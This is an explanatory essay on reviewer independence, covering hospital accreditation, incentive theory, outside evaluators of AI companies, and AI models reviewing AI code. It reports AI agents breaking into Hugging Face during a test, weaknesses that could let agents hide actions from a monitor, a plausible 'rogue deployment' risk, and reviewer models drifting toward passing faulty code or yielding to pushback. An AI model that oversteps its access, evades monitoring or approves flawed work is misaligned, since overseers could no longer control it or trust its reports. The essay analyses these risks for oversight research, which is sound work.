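| 2020, to 4 March | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |

In 2018, the state found 57 deficient hospitals in a sample of 107, and accreditors had missed serious problems at 50 of them. Accreditors therefore missed serious problems at about 88 percent of the deficient hospitals, which is 47 percent of the whole sample.

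The rate of disparity also depends on how common problems are. In 2019 accreditors missed serious problems at seven of the eight deficient home health agencies, almost exactly the same proportion as for hospitals. But the rate is calculated over all 84 agencies in the sample, so it was 8 percent, compared with 42 percent for hospitals.

GAO described this flaw in *Medicare* (2004), pointing out that an accreditor could miss all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79 and still score 18 percent, below the 20 percent at which CMS could take action. CMS agreed with GAO's recommendation to modify the measure, but it was still reporting the same measure for 2019 and 2020.

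#### How bad were the misses?

A miss rate near 90 percent probably overstates the accreditors' failings. CMS counts a whole inspection as a miss if the accreditor missed one serious problem, even if it found others. From 2000 to 2002, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, missed 69 percent of the individual problems that state inspectors found, but GAO counted 78 percent of the deficient hospitals as missed. The Joint Commission also objected that it received no credit for problems it had found and hospitals had corrected before the state inspectors arrived. Some problems may have arisen after the accreditor's inspection, although CMS tried to exclude these.

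Many of the serious problems that accreditors missed concerned buildings, including fire safety, but they missed other kinds of problems too. In 2019, state inspectors found missed building problems at 23 percent of the Joint Commission hospitals they rechecked, and other missed health and safety problems at 31 percent.

The figures cannot show how many misses happened because hospitals choose and pay their accreditors. State inspectors make mistakes too, and two independent inspectors would sometimes disagree. CMS could learn more by rechecking state inspections in the same way and comparing the two miss rates.

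CMS also scored accreditors on measures such as whether their letters contained the required information and whether they notified hospitals on time. Accreditors' average quarterly scores on the measures CMS retired in 2020 had ranged from 85 to 99 percent. That year CMS recognised that the measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors carried out inspections.

### From rechecking to watching

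CMS suspended the rechecks in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Its newest report to Congress, released in September 2025, has no results for 2021 and describes the 2019 and 2020 rechecks as the last of the traditional kind. In June 2026, CMS (2026) announced a final rule that replaces the rechecks with direct observation. State inspectors will accompany accreditors and judge their work as they do it, according to EIN Presswire's *CMS finalizes changes to requirements for accrediting organizations*. The rule also replaces the rate of disparity with a "process disparity rate". It takes effect in June 2027.

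In a press release, CMS (2026) quoted its administrator, Mehmet Oz, asking "who watches the watchmen?" and answering that CMS does. Under the new method, CMS will watch accreditors as they inspect hospitals. This avoids the 60-day gap and spares hospitals a second full inspection. An observer can also see why an accreditor misses things. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) describes accreditors who seemed too rushed to read medical records thoroughly, and one that allowed only two days for a certain kind of small hospital, regardless of what it found.

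People tend to work harder when someone is watching. GAO warned about this in 2004, citing its earlier finding that nursing home inspectors may be more attentive when observed. Watching an accreditor shows whether it is able to find faults, but learning whether it usually finds them takes a recheck it does not expect. CMS could keep a small number of the old rechecks to see how much their results differ from those of observed inspections.

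#### Accreditors who also sell advice

The 2026 rule also settled a February 2024 proposal about conflicts of interest. Some accreditors sell advice to the hospitals they accredit, including mock inspections to prepare them for real ones. Accreditors may no longer conduct mock inspections before a hospital's first inspection or in the 12 months before it renews its accreditation. A hospital with a three-year accreditation can still buy one during the first two years.

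The rule also bars accreditors' owners and staff from inspections of any facility in which they have an interest, and CMS (2026) says this extends to their immediate families. Accreditors that score badly under observation will have to publish an improvement plan. CMS dropped a proposal to collect every inspection report, saying it was still working on the technical details. It can still ask for individual reports.

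Even with the limits on mock inspections, hospitals will continue to choose and pay their accreditors. Several people raised this wider problem when CMS asked for opinions on the consulting business in 2018. One pointed out that accreditors have a financial interest in keeping hospitals accredited and in not annoying them so much that they switch to a competitor.

### Paying for each fault

Paying reviewers for every fault they report may not make them look harder for serious ones. In the inspection game, raising the reward from 10 to 20 halves carelessness, but the game has only one kind of fault. Kaner's testers could choose between hunting for serious bugs and listing trivial ones.

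Suppose a tester has 40 hours, and a trivial bug takes one hour to find while a serious one takes 20. If the company pays 10 per bug, she can earn 400 from trivial bugs or 20 from serious ones. The company would have to pay 200 for each serious bug to make the two equally attractive, and someone would have to decide which bugs were serious.

Some of a tester's useful work, such as talking a developer out of a bad design, produces no bugs to count. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are not. When the tasks compete for the same time, a strong reward for the measured one draws effort away from the other. If the unmeasured work is important enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus, provided people will do some of the work without a bonus. An employer can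 also separate the jobs, for instance by paying outsiders for each security flaw they report and paying its own testers a salary.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) tested this theory in Chinese factories (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*). They offered workers bonuses for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to measure quality. Workers produced more, but the quality of their work fell. This trade-off was statistically significant only among workers normally paid a flat rate. The workers were making goods, not reviewing them, so the result applies to reviewers only by analogy.

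A bonus based on the share of planted faults a tester finds is better than one based on the number of faults she reports, because she cannot raise that share by reporting spelling mistakes. She could, however, find all the planted faults by reporting everything as faulty, so the company would also need to include some work it knows to be sound and deduct money for false alarms.

### The case for opposed advocates

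A reviewer whose pay rises with each fault they find is no longer neutral. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that paying two people to argue opposite sides can be better than paying one neutral person to investigate both.

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a product early, late or on the planned date. Searching for evidence in favour of early release costs 1 and succeeds half the time, as does searching for evidence in favour of delay. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the company should keep the planned date. It cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base pay only on the decision.

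If the company pays a single investigator whenever the date changes, searching one side gives her a 50 percent chance of being paid. Searching both and reporting honestly gives her the same chance, because findings on both sides cancel out, so the second search costs her 1 and gains her nothing. If she did find evidence on both sides, she would profit by hiding the evidence for one side. Paying her when the date stays the same would be no better, since she could earn that money without searching.

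Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays each just over 4 if the decision goes her way. Each wins when her own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 25 percent of the time if both search. Her expected pay is slightly more than the cost of searching, so both search. Neither has a reason to reveal evidence against her own side, but the other advocate is looking for it.

In a software company, the developer often argues for release, so paying the tester to argue against it may restore some balance. Letting the developer rate the tester would then be a mistake, much like letting a lawyer set the opposing lawyer's salary.

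The argument assumes that whoever decides can understand and check the evidence. If advocates can exaggerate or invent it, a reward for winning encourages them to do so. Similar concerns apply to proposals to have AI models debate in front of a human judge. The two sides also need comparable access to information. A bonus for winning would not have helped NASA's safety staff, who usually knew less than the shuttle managers.

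## Outside evaluators of AI companies

AI companies have mostly admitted outside evaluators by choice, whereas a hospital has to let inspectors in if it wants Medicare payments. AI companies usually keep their most advanced models on computers they control, so an evaluator who offends a company may be unable to test its next model. This gives companies some power even over evaluators they don't pay.

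METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, needs the cooperation of some of the companies whose models it reviews. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free computing credit to use them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The tests it marks "no company involvement" were of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, which anyone can download, so METR could test them without asking the companies.

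### Tests before release

Outside evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. In a survey of these tests, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described an arrangement in which evaluators could publish their findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. The company also published its own summary of the findings.

The terms of an evaluation can differ even for the same evaluator. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a version without its usual safeguards, and access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because it drew on sensitive information. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of the report, so readers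 could take them into account, but they could not tell what METR would have written without them.

A month earlier, METR had published a broader study, the Frontier Risk Report, on better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information about how they used those models. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, each company could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control.

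METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the four companies METR studied plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without anyone knowing. METR could evidently publish bad news about companies whose cooperation it needed. Studying the four together may have helped, because a company that withdrew would have stood out.

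Governments also employ evaluators. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Government evaluators do not depend on a company's fees, but under a voluntary agreement they need the company's permission to see anything unpublished.

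The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Developers know their own systems well, so this can save assessors wasted effort. It also lets developers choose when they are reviewed and how thoroughly.

### Six days on the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. According to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave two employees of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site to investigate, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR counts the investigation as work for which it accepts no payment, so OpenAI was not paying it for a favourable report.

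The three investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read. According to METR's report, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so each investigator would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day to cover them all. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

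Mother Jones fairly described the investigation as "not exactly a complete study". But the investigators also reported that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, which OpenAI had little reason to want published. The short visit and the AI assistance probably reduced the investigators' chance of finding problems more than their willingness to report them.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

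OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy was justified, because publishing full instructions for evading a monitor would have been reckless. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, so readers had to take OpenAI's word for it.

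### From the September pledges to the November terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow development and said Anthropic would embed independent evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, says tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company before its release, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, which an evaluator cannot learn by questioning the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

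A day later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. OpenAI said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, which could include source code, training data and saved versions of models from different stages of training. The four have different tasks:

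- Apollo is examining whether training encourages models to undermine oversight, whether they do so in tests or in use inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models.
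- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour.

#### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms for any of the four. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

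Transluce writes its own report. OpenAI can ask it to remove trade secrets and other unpublished information, and Transluce may say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

The table compares these terms with those of METR's two studies.

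| Question | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's Frontier Risk Report | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR and each company, by agreement | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who grants access? | OpenAI | Each company | OpenAI |
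| Who controls publication? | OpenAI had to approve the report | METR, except for unpublished evidence | Transluce, except for redactions and internal-only models |
| Who can end the relationship? | Either side can decline another test | Either side can decline another study | The pilot ends after six weeks; a follow-up needs OpenAI's agreement |

Under the terms, the board committee can learn of findings that the public cannot. If Transluce finds ten problems and four of them occur only in an internal model, the committee can learn of all ten, but the public can learn of at most six. Those four may be the most important, because an internal model can be more advanced than anything on sale.

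#### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but will be hard for Apollo to check, because an unfavourable document may also contain trade secrets, and only OpenAI would know why it withheld the document.

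Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish from conversations. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company ignored a warning during training. Apollo, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains that it cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

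The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from engineers who misremember. But it also means that, in place of the most candid remarks, readers may see only a note that OpenAI would not confirm something. The American public broadcaster NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly would have to expect the company to find out.

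### Does this count as employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She said interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

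OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, which gives it more freedom than a checklist would. But OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover monitoring. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could examine one training run thoroughly without learning whether managers had overruled a safety team elsewhere.

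Goodfire's independence is the least clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might receive another offer has more to lose by annoying OpenAI than a nonprofit does. OpenAI's published protocols include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could matter a good deal if they cover acquisitions as well as jobs.

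By 4 December Apollo was complaining about its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. The report is brief and second-hand, so it is unclear how far the two sides had simply understood the original scope differently. Apollo's right to explain its limits in public seems to have worked, since it complained while the pilot was still running.

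#### The companies' reasons

AI companies worry that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA. The worry is reasonable, because good evaluators work with several companies and can't forget a valuable training method learned at one before visiting the next. For example, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and OpenAI named METR as an assessor two months later.

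A company's Slack messages probably include legal advice, customers' data and private matters about staff, as well as arguments over safety. Giving outside evaluators all of them would expose people who have nothing to do with the assessment. But an evaluator who sees only the documents a company selects is unlikely to learn about a problem that the company has overlooked or would rather not discuss.

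Some precautions protect secrets without limiting what evaluators can ask. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site and made them use OpenAI devices that never left the building. A company could let evaluators search its safety channels on such a device and have them ask before copying anything. If the evaluators have signed a confidentiality agreement, it is harder for the company to justify approving each employee they speak to on security grounds, although some employees may know secrets unrelated to the assessment.

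Mother Jones goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors can examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, so the magazine is not a neutral reviewer either. Financial auditors also depend on their clients for records, but if a client withholds too much, they can refuse to give the clean opinion that a listed company needs. An AI company that shuts out an evaluator usually loses only some goodwill.

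### Three dismissals

An evaluator inside a company depends heavily on employees who know where to look, and the company controls those employees' careers. After Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the attack.

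According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing the employees was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. If they revealed secrets without permission, the company could have dismissed them for that without wanting to discourage contact with evaluators. Public accounts do not settle this, and the fullest ones come from the dismissed employees and from commentators who share their concerns.

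The three see OpenAI's November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already committed the company.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors. The four organisations have no staff of their own at OpenAI who could lose their jobs, so this pressure could reduce what they discover without making them less honest. thezvi also suggests this. Clear written rules on what employees may share would help, especially if someone other than their managers investigated alleged breaches.

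### A proposal for AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning these one-off arrangements into a profession. Auditors would use confidential information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security and to compare the companies' practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and what it does with unreleased models.

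The proposal sets out four levels of assurance:

1. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for advanced AI in general.
2. The second requires more access and less reliance on what the company says. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
3. The third would give more confidence than the second, but is not yet feasible.
4. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. This is not yet feasible either.

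The November pilots seem to fall between the first two levels. Transluce can see internal tests and records that outsiders normally can't, as the second level requires, but it is examining only one part of OpenAI's work.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring them to disclose financial relationships with the companies they audit, which should include any shares they own. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

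The paper recommends a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, with the power to withdraw accreditation. KPMG hired PCAOB inspectors, which shows that such a body would also need protection against job offers from the firms it oversees. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, and these organisations could gain work and influence if companies adopted its recommendations. The paper says that being listed as an author does not imply endorsement of every claim.

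#### Who else could pay?

Evaluators that charge companies no fee still depend on them for access, as METR's position shows. Suppose AI companies pay into a fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. An evaluator that criticises one company keeps its income, but if that company can then refuse it access, the evaluator loses the chance to study the company's next model. Pooled funding would work better if companies had to accept whichever qualified evaluator the fund sent. The Gujarat trial combined a central fund with compulsory assignment.

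Public funding has the same limitation when access is voluntary. It also exposes evaluators to political pressure, particularly if a government wants domestic companies to move quickly. But a government can require companies to grant access if they want to sell to it, and Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits.

One proposal is for governments to clarify whether insurance covers harm from AI. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to know about faults before it sells a policy, so it has good reason to hire a strict evaluator, much like the buyers who paid for factory audits. The incentive is weaker for disasters that the policy excludes or that are too large for the insurer to pay for.

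Another approach is for the government to license private verifiers and let AI companies choose among them. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted this idea, and California's SB 813 proposed a version of it in 2025. Under the bill as introduced, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers could have used their certificates as a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage.

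Private verifiers may be able to recruit specialists and update their methods faster than a government agency. If a certificate protected companies from lawsuits, they would have a strong reason to seek one. But if every licensed verifier's certificate gives the same protection, companies can choose a lenient verifier, just as motorists can choose a lenient garage for an emissions test. Assigning verifiers at random would remove that choice, and a regulator could recheck a sample of certificates and withdraw licences from verifiers who missed too many problems.

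### What the rules require

Public rules and proposals deal with some of these powers and leave others with the company. California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to identify an auditor with a bad record, but companies could still choose any auditor on it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show that a company meets its legal duties. The company normally chooses the evaluator. It may go without one if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched in good time and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while qualified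 evaluators are scarce, but it would become a loophole if companies set terms that good evaluators refused.

In the United States, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that companies would police themselves. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed.

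Courts can obtain information that a voluntary evaluator cannot. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, OpenAI cannot choose its opponent or restrict it to speaking with approved employees, though it can contest what it has to hand over. Lawsuits are also slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

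### Measuring what evaluators miss

AI evaluation already has some of the safeguards that researchers have studied in older audit markets. METR and Transluce work without fees, which removes one reason to be lenient. Evaluators can often disclose the restrictions on their work, and Transluce's full findings go to a board committee. OpenAI's pilots do not include random assignment of assessors or bonuses for accuracy, two of the measures that the Gujarat trial combined. The published terms also do not mention rechecking the assessors' work, so the pilots are unlikely to show what share of problems the assessors miss.

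Overlapping assessments could give a rough estimate. Suppose OpenAI let both Apollo and METR examine the same training run without telling each other what they found. Apollo reports 12 problems and METR reports 10, and six appear in both reports. Apollo has therefore found six of METR's ten, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the problems, there were

12/0.6 = 20

in total. Together they reported 16, so about four remain.

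The estimate assumes that a problem METR finds is no easier for Apollo to find than any other. This is probably too optimistic, because both would tend to notice the obvious problems and might miss the same subtle ones, particularly if they used similar AI agents to read the records. The true number missed could be well above four. Planting records of known misbehaviour would improve the estimate. If OpenAI prepared these records, the assessors would have to trust it not to choose easy examples, so it would be better for a third organisation to prepare them.

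## AI systems that review other AI systems

Software companies increasingly use one AI model to review code that another has written. The reviewing model's developers trained it to get high scores, and its operator decides whether to keep or replace it. It may also have acquired its own goals during training. Although the model has no salary or performance appraisal, and so no incentives in the ordinary sense, any of these can make it depend on the producer, much as a human reviewer does.

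### What takes the place of an incentive

When a model is trained to review code by reinforcement learning, it writes many reviews, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes the kinds of review that scored well more likely. If the developers whose code the model reviewed give the scores, those scores are upward ratings, and they directly shape how the model reviews.

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers approve of 90 percent of passes, 70 percent of correct rejections and 20 percent of false alarms, and that each approval earns the model a point. Passing code then scores better on average than rejecting it, even when the code is certainly faulty, so training on these approvals pushes the model towards passing everything. The company could deduct a point whenever the model passes a planted fault. If the model could not tell planted faults from real ones, rejecting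 code that is certainly faulty would score better only if more than a fifth of all faulty code had planted faults.

The operator's choice of reviewer has a similar effect without further training. Suppose a company tries two versions of a reviewer on the same code, which contains 100 faults. The strict version catches 80 of them and raises 40 false alarms, while the lenient one catches 48 and raises 10. If developers complain about every false alarm and a quarter of the faults each version correctly flags, the strict version draws 60 complaints and the lenient one 22. A manager who wants fewer complaints keeps the lenient version, and missed faults rise from 20 to 52. The same thing happens if an engineer keeps rewriting the model's instructions until the developers it slows down stop complaining. Both can happen without anyone intending leniency or the model receiving the complaints.

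A learned goal, such as pleasing whoever the model is talking to, would be the closest thing to a human motive, but it is also the hardest to establish. A model may approve faulty code because it missed the fault or because its training rewarded approval, and the verdict is the same in both cases.

### How much a model reviewer misses

The operator also decides how hard the reviewer works. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason and test before they answer, and higher settings cost more. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude models reviewed the same 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. AI agents had written the changes, all of which passed a standard benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a check of the results marked 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the code and run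 their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% at every setting |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6–9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6–20% |

At low effort, Opus gave 18 verdicts without any reasoning beforehand. All 18 were passes, including six for wrong changes.

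A review by Opus cost about 12 cents at high effort and 4 cents at low effort. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 changes a month and a sixth are wrong, roughly the share in the benchmark. Low effort would save about $760 a month but let through about 360 more wrong changes. If the team that wrote the code also pays for the review, it has the same power over the reviewer as the shuttle programme had over NASA's safety staff.

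The miss rates may be overstated, because the stricter tests may have checked for things the original requests did not require. An AI model that checked the labels judged that the failing test did so for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Among the other 23, Opus still accepted about 22 percentage points fewer at high effort than at low, but with so few changes the difference could be due to chance. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before every code submission, so they had little to gain from reporting that every setting accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong changes.

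### Do models favour their own work?

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may simply write good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score with a separate assessment of the same answer and treats only the difference as bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a similar method for medical answers and finds that every judge, including models whose answers rarely came first, ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did.

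The AI judges' bias toward their own answers was about 8 percent smaller when they could see which model had written each answer, so hiding the names did not solve the problem. The judges apparently favored answers similar to those they would have written, whether or not the answers were labeled.

Some models underrate their own work. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found that judges' bias towards their own answers ranged from −38 to +90 percent. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. Among models built on Alibaba's Qwen, the judge favoured the related model's output in nine of the 12 pairings of different models. Twelve coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a family bias.

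Most of these studies asked judges to score or rank answers rather than look for faults. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, came closer to ordinary review. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 hard or medium problems and then correct each other's programs or their own, without running them. Of the 33 programs GPT-5.5 had gotten wrong, Claude repaired 26 and GPT-5.5 repaired 21, so GPT-5.5 could evidently find most of its own errors.

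### Whether a second model adds much

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies.

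Shared errors can look like favouritism. A judge model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it, even if it has no bias toward that model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, because a judge cannot credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

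Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *c*, the panel is worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6.

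The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because people often disagree about such sentences. But on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Pairs of models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs.

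Other tasks give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product information in online shops, and estimated that the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Here models from the same family were clearly more alike, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The panel still did better than any single judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

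People also make the same errors as one another, though less than models do. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, different people wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A different model can still help find faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. These results come from a single author,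 who excluded one batch of Claude's reviews because its origin was uncertain.

A second reviewer can also do harm. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude's corrections raised GPT-5.5's share of working programs from 71.6 to 89.7 percent, but GPT-5.5's corrections lowered Claude's share from 91.4 to 82.8 percent, repairing three programs and breaking 13. Claude had already solved 106 of the 116 problems, so GPT-5.5 had 106 programs it could break and only 10 it could fix. GPT-5.5's programs with Claude's corrections still did slightly worse than Claude's own, so Claude may simply have been solving the problems again.

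### When the producer objects

Developers who disagree with an AI reviewer's verdict can usually reply to it. In an early study, Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user just questioned them. Models have changed a lot since then, but a reviewer that did this would let developers get flawed work approved by arguing.

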